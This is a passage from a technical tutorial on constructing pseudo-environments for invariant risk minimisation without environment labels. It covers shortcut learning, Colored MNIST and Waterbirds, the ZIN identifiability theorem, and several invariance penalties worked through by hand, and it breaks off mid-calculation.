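# Building pseudo-environments for invariant risk minimisation when environment labels are missing

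## Why invariant learning needs environments, and why their labels go missing

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictive model to rely on relations between input and label that hold under many conditions, and to ignore relations that hold only under some. It does this by comparing several *environments*, which are subsets of the training data, each collected under one set of conditions (one hospital, say, or one camera) and each with its own joint distribution of input and label. IRM therefore needs a label for each training example showing which environment it came from. These labels are often missing, and anyone who still wants to use IRM must then build *pseudo-environments*, which are subsets derived from a proxy or guessed by an algorithm and used in place of recorded environments.

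### How ordinary training picks up a shortcut

Most supervised learning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts one label. Its average over the pooled data does not depend on *why* a feature predicts the label, so the model can lower the average by using any feature that improves its predictions on that data.

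*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) retells a standard example about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A network can reach zero training error by labelling green pictures as cows and beige pictures as camels, then memorising the few exceptions. On new pictures, the colour rule still works for cows on grass but fails for cows on beaches, because the network has not memorised those pictures.

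Background colour is a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between environments. (Much of the literature calls this a "spurious feature".) An *invariant feature*, such as the animal's shape, keeps its relation to the label in every environment under consideration. Networks also tend to learn whichever predictive feature is simplest to fit, and textures, colour casts and watermarks are usually simpler than shapes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) discusses this tendency as simplicity bias. One of the paper's medical examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia.

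Held-out data seldom expose the problem. If the validation set comes from the same pool as the training set, the shortcut works there too, so accuracy looks fine. More data of the same kind does not help, since it contains the same correlation.

### From invariant prediction to IRM

The idea of using several environments against this problem comes from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) wanted to find which measured variables directly cause a target $Y$. They used the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all of its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the system without changing the mechanism that produces $Y$. The distribution of $Y$ given another set of variables, such as its effects, may shift.

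Their procedure looks for variables in the invariant set by fitting a regression of $Y$ on every subset of the variables and testing whether the coefficients and the spread of errors are the same in each environment. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables common to all the remaining subsets. If the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every variable in the output belongs to the invariant set.

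With a single environment, the procedure returns no variables. The empty subset passes the test because there is no second environment to compare against, so no variable belongs to every subset that passes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the procedure could in principle identify.

The procedure also needs a list of meaningful variables. An image has only pixels, and no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore replaced the search over subsets of variables with a search over *representations*: functions $\Phi$, in practice neural networks, that turn an input into a vector of features. A classifier $w$ then maps the features to a prediction. Write $R^e$ for the risk, meaning the average loss, in environment $e$. In the notation of Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization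 Games*, IRM is the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The goal is to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment and, among such representations, to choose the one that predicts best. The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment, so this is a two-level problem that is hard to solve directly. In practice, people replace the constraint with an *invariance penalty*, a term in the training loss that grows as the predictor departs from invariance.

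There is a second way to write the constraint, and it is often the easier one to reason with. Under the usual losses the best prediction from $\Phi(x)$ is the expected label given $\Phi(x)$. One classifier can be best everywhere only if that expectation is the same everywhere. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call this the environment invariance constraint:

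$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2\,] \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and all pairs } e_1, e_2.$$

The two forms are equivalent when $w$ may be any function. If $w$ must be linear, the first can hold without the second. For example, a representation that maps every input to zero makes all linear classifiers equally good, so the first form holds even if the average label differs between environments.

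Useless representations can satisfy the second form too. For example, a representation that maps every input to the same constant satisfies it whenever the average label is the same in all environments. This is why the objective keeps the sum of risks.

With only one environment, IRM reduces to ERM, because the classifier that is best in that environment is automatically best in every environment and the constraint rules nothing out. Splitting one data set into random halves doesn't help, since both halves follow the same distribution. It is less clear how many environments are enough. For linear models with $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, the guarantee proved by Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments that differ sufficiently from one another, which is a lot for any realistic input. In their experiments two were often sufficient, but they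 could not extend the proof to the nonlinear case.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is a small artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built in four steps from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$.
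3. Copy $y$ to a colour code $z$, and flip $z$ with probability $p^e$. This probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the image red if $z=1$ and green if $z=0$.

Shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees more often than that in training and far less often at test. The last row of the table uses Bayes' rule to give the probability that a red image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1, assuming the two classes are equally common.

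| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Label is 1, given a red digit from 5 to 9 | 92% | 96% | 25% |

In an equal mix of the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour indicate different labels, colour is right more often, so the most accurate rule on the pooled data uses colour alone. This rule is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate at test. ERM learns colour because doing so minimises its objective, so the problem is the objective, not the optimiser. The equal-conditional condition selects shape instead, because the expected label given shape alone is the same in both training environments. The expected label given colour differs between them (80% against 90% for red), as does the expected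 label given both features.

The measured results come close to this arithmetic. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, presumably because the network memorised some of the exceptions. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. A predictor that uses shape alone can reach at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels are noise with respect to shape.

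With the same numbers, which feature looks invariant depends on the *partition*, the assignment of every training example to an environment or pseudo-environment. Suppose we discard the environment labels, pool the training images, and split them by whether shape agrees with the label. Shape now agrees 100% of the time in one subset and 0% in the other. Colour agrees 85% of the time in both, because the colour flips do not depend on the label flips. A learner looking for invariance on this partition would keep colour and drop shape, the opposite of what we want. Arjovsky and colleagues warn in general terms that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance of interest.

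### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

Colored MNIST comes with environments, while Waterbirds, the other data set that recurs in this literature, comes with *groups*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the shortcut is the background, water or land. Label and background together define four groups. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

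Average accuracy hides how the model performs on those birds, but *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the group it handles worst, reveals it. In the standard training run of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. They could measure accuracy on the rare groups well because they had placed the validation and test birds evenly across the two backgrounds. A validation set drawn at random from skewed data would not allow this.

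Their remedy was *group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), which trains the model to minimise the highest group loss, $\max_g \mathbb{E}_g[\ell]$, instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time. Group DRO reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when training was stopped after one pass through the data. Stopping early, or using some other strong regularisation, is important because a large network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group, so minimising the highest loss can improve it little.

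The four groups cannot simply serve as environments for IRM, because the label never varies within a group. The expected label is 1 in both waterbird groups and 0 in both landbird groups whatever the representation, so only a representation that already separates the classes perfectly could satisfy the equal-conditional condition. Environments for Waterbirds must each contain both labels and differ in how often background and label agree. Creager and colleagues give an example of such a partition, with most birds on their usual background in one subset and on the other background in the second.

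Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, measured how much accuracy is lost without the labels, for a method that rebalances the training set and does not use IRM. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8% when an algorithm guessed which examples broke the shortcut, and to 85.8% with the true group labels, so guessing recovered most of the gain on this data set. Waterbirds is a simple case, with one shortcut that is known in advance. Even so, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that it contains mislabelled birds, and an algorithm that looks for unusual examples may pick those up as well.

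### Why the labels are missing

Sometimes the environment information was never recorded in usable form. Images collected from the web usually come as one pool, with no reliable record of who took them, where or with what. A team may also merge data from several sources and keep only the inputs and labels. Creager and colleagues give privacy as another reason, since a hospital may know which patient group a record belongs to but be unable to release that information. Adding environment labels by hand is expensive and requires annotators to know what the shortcut is. Delzer and Bender found that manual annotation is often infeasible, and that the automated tool they tried instead performed poorly on complex features and very small minority groups.

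Even when metadata are plentiful, it can be unclear which variable should define the environments. A medical image may carry a device number, a hospital, a department and a date, each of which partitions the data differently. If a marker in the corner of the X-ray differs by hospital, its relation to the diagnosis may also vary between hospitals. That relation might barely change from month to month, in which case training on a split by month would not discourage the model from using the marker. The number of environments can also be unknown, and *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) addresses this problem for trajectories of physical systems.

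Peters and colleagues had already considered making environments out of data from a single setting. They advised splitting the data on a variable that the target does not influence, such as one that precedes it in time. Under their causal model, the relation between the target and its direct causes is then the same in each subset. They left open whether the subsets would differ enough to identify those causes.

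### The order of work

A substitute for missing environments is best built in a fixed order, because an early mistake can go unnoticed through every later step.

1. State the assumption: which relation should stay the same, which should change, and what licenses that belief. The training data alone cannot settle this.
2. Choose an invariance penalty, since a partition that is informative for one penalty may be nearly invisible to another.
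3. Build the partition, from image statistics, from the errors of a first model, from recorded side information, or by learning it together with the final model.
4. Test the partition before training on it. The shortcut's relation to the label should differ between the subsets, and the relation worth keeping should not.
5. Train the invariant model.
6. Judge the result on data where the shortcut fails, such as the test environment of Colored MNIST or the smallest group of Waterbirds. A low penalty on the pseudo-environments is no substitute for this, because the partition that sorted digits by whether shape matched the label would also reward a colour classifier with a low penalty.

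## What must be assumed before any split can work

Anyone who knows how Colored MNIST was made can see that sorting its digits by whether shape matches the label is a mistake, but the images and labels alone do not show this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, the joint distribution of inputs and labels does not determine which features are invariant. Every method for building pseudo-environments therefore depends on an assumption from outside the data.

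### Two causal stories behind one data set

Their counterexample reduces Colored MNIST to three binary variables: label, shape and colour. The two labels are equally common. In the pooled training data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the probability of each outcome is the label's probability multiplied by the probabilities of the shape and the colour given that label.

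| Outcome | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both agree with the label | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape agrees | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Only colour agrees | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Neither agrees | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

Two opposite causal processes produce these numbers, each by mixing two environments of equal size.

- **Shape causes the label.** Draw the shape by a fair coin and set the label equal to it with probability 0.75. Then copy the label to the colour, correctly with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.
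- **Colour causes the label.** Draw the colour by a fair coin and set the label equal to it with probability 0.85. Then copy the label to the shape, correctly with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

If shape is the cause, the probability that both features agree with the label is 0.75 × (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6375. If colour is the cause, it is 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.7)/2, which is also 0.6375. The other three rows also match.

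Anyone with the environment labels could tell the two processes apart, because only the shortcut's accuracy changes between environments. Once the data are pooled without labels, that difference can't be detected, even by collecting more pooled data.

Each candidate split supports the feature that we did not use to make it, so we cannot choose between the splits without already knowing which feature is the shortcut. Suppose we split the data by whether colour agrees with the label. Shape is then right in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of one subset and 0.1125/0.15 = 75% of the other, so it looks perfectly invariant, while colour is always right in the first subset and always wrong in the second. Splitting by shape agreement reverses this, as we saw earlier, because colour is right 85% of the time in both subsets and so looks perfectly invariant.

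### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features and $X_s$ the shortcuts, and let $P(X,Y)$ be any distribution pooled from several environments, with $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$. Their Theorem 1 states that another choice of invariant features $X'_v$ and shortcuts $X'_s$, together with some noise variables, generates exactly the same $P(X,Y)$, even though $X'_v$ contains at least one of the old shortcuts.

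When there is a single invariant feature, the proof builds the alternative process directly:

1. Let the old shortcut be the new cause, $X'_v = X_s$, with its distribution unchanged.
2. Draw a uniform random number $\eta_1$ and generate the label as $Y' = F^{-1}_{Y\mid X_s}(\eta_1)$, where $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the label's cumulative distribution given the shortcut. The new label then depends on $X_s$ exactly as the old label did.
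3. Generate the old invariant feature from the label and the shortcut in the same way, using a second random number. This is the new shortcut, $X'_s$.
4. Multiply the three distributions together:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

When there are several invariant features, the proof moves one of them into the shortcut set, moves the shortcuts into the invariant set, and keeps the other invariant features where they are.

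The last step uses the chain rule of probability, which lets us factor a joint distribution in any order. The alternative process need not be plausible. For cow photographs, it would have the grass determine whether the animal is a cow. We reject that process because we already know that grass doesn't make an animal a cow, and the theorem shows that this kind of knowledge must come from outside the data.

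Strength of association cannot take its place. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the label, which measures how much the features reveal about the label. Several of the highest-ranked groups consisted mostly of spurious features.

### Colored MNIST with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues then built MCOLOR, a data set that follows the second causal story. Colour is the invariant feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time everywhere. Shape is the shortcut, and its agreement with the label drops to 10% at test time.

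They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that do not need environment labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, builds pseudo-environments from the errors of a reference model, which is trained first, usually by ERM. Learning from failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a biased first model gets wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

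| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| IRM with true environment labels | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |

EIIL matches IRM on Colored MNIST without any environment labels, but its test accuracy on MCOLOR is only 17.8%, far below that of ordinary training (ERM). The training accuracies help to explain this. ERM, EIIL and LfF each have nearly the same training accuracy on both data sets, because the pooled distribution of shape, colour and label is the same in both. A method that uses only that distribution has no basis for treating the two data sets differently. EIIL relies on shape in both cases, which is right for Colored MNIST but wrong for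 MCOLOR. IRM's training accuracy changes from 71.4% to 84.9% because the environment labels lead it to use a different feature.

ERM reaches 80.1% on MCOLOR because it relies on colour, as it does on Colored MNIST, and colour happens to be invariant on MCOLOR. The score is therefore not evidence of robustness. Similarly, a good result for environment inference on Colored MNIST shows that the method's assumption suits that dataset, not that the method can find invariant features in general.

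### Two conditions on a proxy

If inputs and labels are not enough, the missing information may come from an *auxiliary variable*, which is anything else recorded about an example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues call this variable $Z$, and their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to pseudo-environments using $Z$ alone. They write $H(Y\mid A)$ for the lowest loss a classifier can achieve when predicting the label $Y$ from $A$. With cross-entropy loss and a hard partition, this is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $A$ is known.

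The *invariance-preserving condition* requires that, for every function $\rho$,

$$H(Y\mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v).$$

In words, once we know the invariant features, no grouping based on the proxy tells us anything more about the label. The *non-invariance-distinguishing condition* requires that for every shortcut $X_s^k$ there is some function $\rho$ and some constant $C>0$ with

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k) - H(Y\mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C.$$

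So if we know only a shortcut, some grouping based on the proxy must tell us more about the label.

The preserving condition rules out any proxy that is a direct cause or an effect of the label. It can also rule out proxies that look harmless. Suppose two hospitals have different rates of pneumonia, and the lungs in an X-ray leave some doubt about the diagnosis. The hospital's name may then help to predict the diagnosis even after accounting for the lungs. Splitting by hospital would penalise a model for using the lungs as well as for using the hospital's marker in the corner of the image.

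Lin and colleagues prove that the condition also fails if $\rho$ can depend on the label, on the input and label together, or on the index of each example. In the two-feature example, for instance, knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label. If an algorithm can place examples one at a time, it can separate those whose shape agrees with the label from the rest. The uncertainty within each subset then falls to zero, so shape looks as unstable as a feature can be, even when it is the true cause.

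EIIL assigns examples individually, so Lin and colleagues count it among the violations. It therefore loses the guarantee, but it can still work on some data sets, as its 67.2% on Colored MNIST shows. EIIL fixes its partition using the reference model and does not search for the worst partition for each representation.

The distinguishing condition rules out proxies that are too weak. Random halves fail it, and so does a split by month when the shortcut behaves the same way all year. The true environments of Colored MNIST satisfy it, but only narrowly. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled data and an average of 0.595 bits within the two environments, a difference of about 0.014 bits. The forbidden split by shape agreement changes the uncertainty that remains after knowing the shape by 0.811 bits, more than fifty times as much. A search for the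 partition with the largest penalty can therefore select the wrong one unless something restricts what it may use.

Recorded environments need this kind of variation too, and a few very different ones can be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measured how much the average value of the shortcut features, given the invariant ones, differs between environments. If it does not differ, the invariant part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. In one version of their linear model, where the environments expose every shortcut direction, the number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of this difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data required.

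Even when the environments vary, the direct causes of the label may not be the only invariant set. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) points out that adding other variables to the direct causes leaves the set invariant, as long as none of those variables is an effect of the label. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set, provided the environments meet two conditions.

### How far the necessity claim goes

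Lin and colleagues prove that their two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features, given a suitable penalty weight and three further assumptions. The classifier must be flexible enough to come close to the best possible loss. Adding other features to a shortcut must not make its penalty vanish. Every feature must also carry some information about the label that the others lack.

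The ZIN paper also calls the two conditions necessary, but it proves this only for ZIN's own objective, in a setting where the method switches individual features on or off. It does not show that every method needs them. If the preserving condition fails, some other selection of features scores better on ZIN's objective than the correct one, and ZIN drops invariant features. If the distinguishing condition fails, ZIN can add a shortcut that improves prediction without increasing the penalty. The proof of this second result also assumes that two features which are each invariant under a partition remain invariant when combined.

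The preserving condition covers every function of the proxy because ZIN searches over all of them. With a single split built by hand, the invariant relation only has to hold across that split, which is a weaker requirement on the proxy. But that split has to expose every shortcut, whereas ZIN can use a different grouping for each. For example, a split by camera may expose a colour cast but not a watermark.

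We cannot verify either condition directly, because both refer to features we have not yet identified. Lin and colleagues advise using causal knowledge to choose a proxy that is related to some of the variables in the system and is either unconnected to the label or connected to it only through the invariant features.

A weaker check is possible. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measured the association between constructed environments and labels, then tested whether an ERM model's predictions could account for it. If they can, the split adds little information about the label beyond what the inputs contain. But the preserving condition concerns only the invariant features, and the inputs also include the shortcuts. The bad split by shape agreement would pass this check because both labels are equally common in each subset, which leaves no association to account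 for.

### The same obstacle for graph data

The problem affects graphs, such as molecules, as well as images. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies graphs in which one part has a stable relation to the label and another part is a shortcut. Suppose the invariant part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in two environments, while the shortcut part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. If we pool equal amounts of data from each environment, both parts disagree 20% of the time, so we could swap them without changing the distribution. The paper proves that there are pairs of training sets like this for which any algorithm must fail on at least one of the two.

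Generating artificial environments has the same difficulty. Some graph methods split each graph into a supposedly invariant part and a supposed shortcut, then recombine parts from different graphs. If the method mistakes one part for the other, the true invariant part is paired with labels at random, while the shortcut keeps its full association with the label.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that would make learning possible. *Variation sufficiency* requires every shortcut's relation to the label to differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant part's relation stays the same. *Variation consistency* requires the invariant part and the shortcut to differ in how strongly they are associated with the label in every training environment. They prefer these assumptions to ZIN's approach because graphs often lack auxiliary variables and ZIN's requirements cannot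 be verified without further assumptions.

They also write that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the numbers do not support this. When shape is the cause, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, against 80% and 90% for colour. When colour is the cause, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, against 80% and 70% for shape. Neither case contains a tie and both have a shortcut that varies, so both satisfy the two assumptions, yet they produce the same pooled data. Variation consistency excludes ties, but it does not determine which feature is the cause and which is the shortcut, as we need to do here.

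Their own method, GALA, needs another source for this information. Its theorem also requires two subsets of the training data in which the shortcut differs, and GALA tries to obtain them by separating the examples a first model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. In the synthetic experiments, the shortcut was also weaker in the validation graphs than in the training graphs, which gives model selection some information about which part is unstable.

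In the experiments, test accuracy depended heavily on whether the invariant part or the shortcut was stronger. When the invariant part was clearly stronger, GIL, a graph method that infers environment labels, reached 83.5%, compared with 77.3% for ERM. When the shortcut was clearly stronger, GIL fell to 40.1%, slightly below ERM's 42.7%, while GALA reached 72.5%.

### What methods assume instead

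Most methods that use only inputs and labels assume something about how networks learn, usually that they learn the shortcut first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, under a simplified model of both the data and the network, that the network learns the shortcut faster early in training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) cautions that methods that rely on a first model's errors assume the network learns the shortcut and the invariant feature in separate phases. This assumption holds when the shortcut is trivial to learn by comparison. When the phases overlap, these methods have trouble telling the minority examples from the rest.

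The main families of methods make the following assumptions:

- Image statistics: the shortcut shows up in simple measurements such as average colour, and the invariant relation holds across their whole range.
- Errors of a reference model, as in EIIL and LfF: the reference model relies heavily or entirely on the shortcut.
- Errors of a reference model stopped early: there is a point in training when the model has learned the shortcut but not yet the invariant feature.
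- Feature strength, as in *Let Samples Speak* (2025): a model becomes biased only when the shortcut is the stronger feature.
- Side information, as in ZIN: the proxy adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, and adds something when only a shortcut is known.
- Learning the split from inputs and labels together with the model, as in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021): shortcuts differ more between the inferred clusters than invariant features do.

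## How to compute an invariance penalty

A partition influences training only through the penalty, so the choice of penalty decides which differences between environments count against the model. With $m$ environments and a predictor $f$, the training objective is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\,P(f),$$

where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$, $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. The four penalties below differ in what they compare across environments.

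### IRMv1: the slope of the risk

Arjovsky and colleagues reduced each minimisation inside IRM's constraint to a single derivative, and called the result IRMv1.

1. **Replace optimality with a zero gradient.** For the usual convex losses, a linear classifier $w$ is optimal in an environment exactly when the gradient of $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ with respect to $w$ is zero.
2. **Allow only linear classifiers.** This weakens the constraint, as we saw earlier.
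3. **Fix the classifier.** Doubling the representation and halving the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scale of $w$ is arbitrary. With a single output we can set $w=1$ and let the representation produce the prediction $f(x)$ itself.
4. **Square the derivatives and add them up.**

$$P_{\text{IRMv1}}(f) = \sum_e \left(\frac{d}{dw}\,R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

The derivative shows whether the loss in one environment would fall if we multiplied every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1. IRMv1 penalises any nonzero slope in each environment. For the squared loss $(f-y)^2$, the slope is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(f-y)]$, which needs only the outputs and labels already available during training, so the penalty adds almost no computation.

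Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, show what the single scalar gives up. Under squared loss, the full IRM condition for a predictor $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\,y\mid f(x)=o\,] = o \quad\text{for every output value } o,$$

and since the right side is the same in every environment, the left side must be too. The scalar version keeps only one equation per environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f y] = \mathbb{E}_e[f^2].$$

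Here the right side can itself change between environments, so the equation can hold in all of them without their agreeing on anything.

Suppose a predictor outputs 0.5 for half of the examples and 1 for the other half. In the first environment, the average labels for these two outputs are 0.5 and 1, so the predictor is exactly right and the slope is zero. In the second, they are 0.9 and 0.8, so the higher output goes with the lower average label. The slope there is still zero because $0.5\times(0.5-0.9)$ and $1\times(1-0.8)$ cancel, so IRMv1 gives this predictor a penalty of zero.

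Minimising the training loss can also favour such solutions. In a linear regression with one invariant feature, one shortcut and two environments, Huh and Baidya found four predictors that satisfy the scalar equations exactly: the correct predictor, one that is zero everywhere, and two that use the shortcut. One of the shortcut predictors had a lower training loss than the correct predictor. In Colored MNIST, however, if the predictor is a weighted sum of colour and shape, the equations have only two solutions, the correct shape predictor and zero.

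### V-REx: the risk itself

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise the variance of the risks:

$$P_{\text{V-REx}}(f) = \operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

The penalty is half the average squared difference between the risks over all pairs of environments. The idea is that if a model's risk changes between the training environments, it may change further in the same direction at test time, so a model with equal risks is safer. Equalising the risks can require making the model worse in its best environment, as it must on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments.

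V-REx needs the least extra computation of the four, since ordinary training already computes the risks. It has a serious weakness when some environments are harder than others, because even the correct predictor then has unequal risks. It can also miss a shortcut whose failures average out.

### The regret penalty: the gap to the best local classifier

A more literal test of IRM's constraint is to fit a separate classifier in each environment and see whether it beats the shared one. Lin and colleagues use this in ZIN, with one extra classifier $w_e$ per environment:

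$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{w_1,\dots,w_m}\; R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_e\Big[R^e(w\circ\Phi) - R^e(w_e\circ\Phi)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the risk on the pooled data. The maximisation trains each $w_e$ to minimise the loss in its own environment, because that loss enters with a minus sign. Each difference in the sum is called a *regret*. Lin and colleagues divide each environment's total loss by the size of the whole data set, so small environments count for less. The calculations below instead use the average loss within each environment.

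If the local classifiers can be any function and have finished training, the regret under squared loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(w(\Phi(x)) - \mathbb{E}_e[y\mid\Phi(x)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero in every environment only if the shared classifier gives the correct expected label everywhere. IRMv1 uses a weaker form of this condition.

Regret can reveal a shortcut even when the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are both zero. Suppose red and green are equally common, and that red predicts its class correctly 90% of the time in the first environment and green 80%, with the two figures swapped in the second. With labels of plus and minus 1, a predictor that outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green has a risk of 0.51 in both environments, so V-REx is zero. The IRMv1 slopes are also zero. A local classifier would output 0.8 for the more reliable colour and 0.6 for the other, with the appropriate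 signs. This would lower the risk to 0.50, so the predictor's regret is 0.01 in each environment.

The regret penalty requires one extra classifier per environment and turns a plain minimisation into a minimax problem. The representation is shared, so only the last part of the network needs copies. The penalty's accuracy also depends on the local classifiers. If they have not caught up with a changing representation, the regret is too small, or even negative. If they are flexible enough to memorise a small environment, it is too large, even when the relation between features and label is the same everywhere.

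### Class-conditional matching: the average prediction for each class

The last penalty reverses the conditioning. IRM compares the average label among examples with the same prediction, while class-conditional matching compares the average prediction among examples with the same label. With squared distances it is

$$P_{\text{match}}(f) = \sum_c\sum_{e<e'}\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(x)\mid y=c] - \mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(x)\mid y=c]\,\Big\|^2,$$

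where $c$ runs over the classes. For a classifier, $f(x)$ can be the vector of predicted probabilities. If a model calls 95% of the waterbirds in one subset waterbirds but only 60% of those in another, something other than the bird is probably affecting its predictions.

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, considered data where a simple shortcut holds for most examples and fails for a minority. They inferred groups with the method of Creager and colleagues, then encouraged similar predictions across those groups throughout training. This often did better than other invariance penalties in their experiments on three synthetic data sets.

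The appearance of the minority images matters. Ahmed and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in 80% of the training images, then tested on digits in one another's colours. Test accuracy was 38.7% when the remaining 20% of the training images had entirely new colours, and 97.6% when they used the other digits' colours. Swapped colours give the network direct evidence against the colour rule. Without that evidence, as when the minority images are merely unusual, a penalty has less information to use.

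For labels of plus and minus 1, Huh and Baidya analyse a simpler form of matching that requires $\mathbb{E}_e[f y]$ to be equal in all environments. This constraint is linear for a linear predictor, so it has none of the spurious intersections that IRMv1 can have. They prove that it removes every shortcut in a linear problem if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions and the environments differ in sufficiently independent ways. Their analysis assumes that the classes are equally common in every environment.

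Matching takes little compute, but each training batch must contain examples of every class from every environment. If a pseudo-environment lacks a class, that class has no average there. The penalty also compares only averages, so predictions that vary widely in one environment and hardly at all in another can go unpenalised.

### Colored MNIST by hand

We compare IRMv1, V-REx and the regret penalty on one example, Colored MNIST. We code the label, colour and shape of each image as plus or minus 1 and use the loss $(f-y)^2$. If a feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, its correlation with the label is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. Colour has correlations $\rho_1=0.6$ and $\rho_2=0.8$ with the label in the two training environments, and shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both.

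A predictor that multiplies colour by a weight $a$ has risk $1-2a\rho_e+a^2$ in environment $e$. On the pooled data the best weight is the average correlation, $a=0.7$. The three penalties then follow from short formulas:

- the IRMv1 slope is $2a(a-\rho_e)$, or $1.4\times(0.7-0.6)=0.14$ in the first environment and $-0.14$ in the second;
- the risks are 0.65 and 0.37, each 0.14 away from their mean, so their variance is $0.14^2$;
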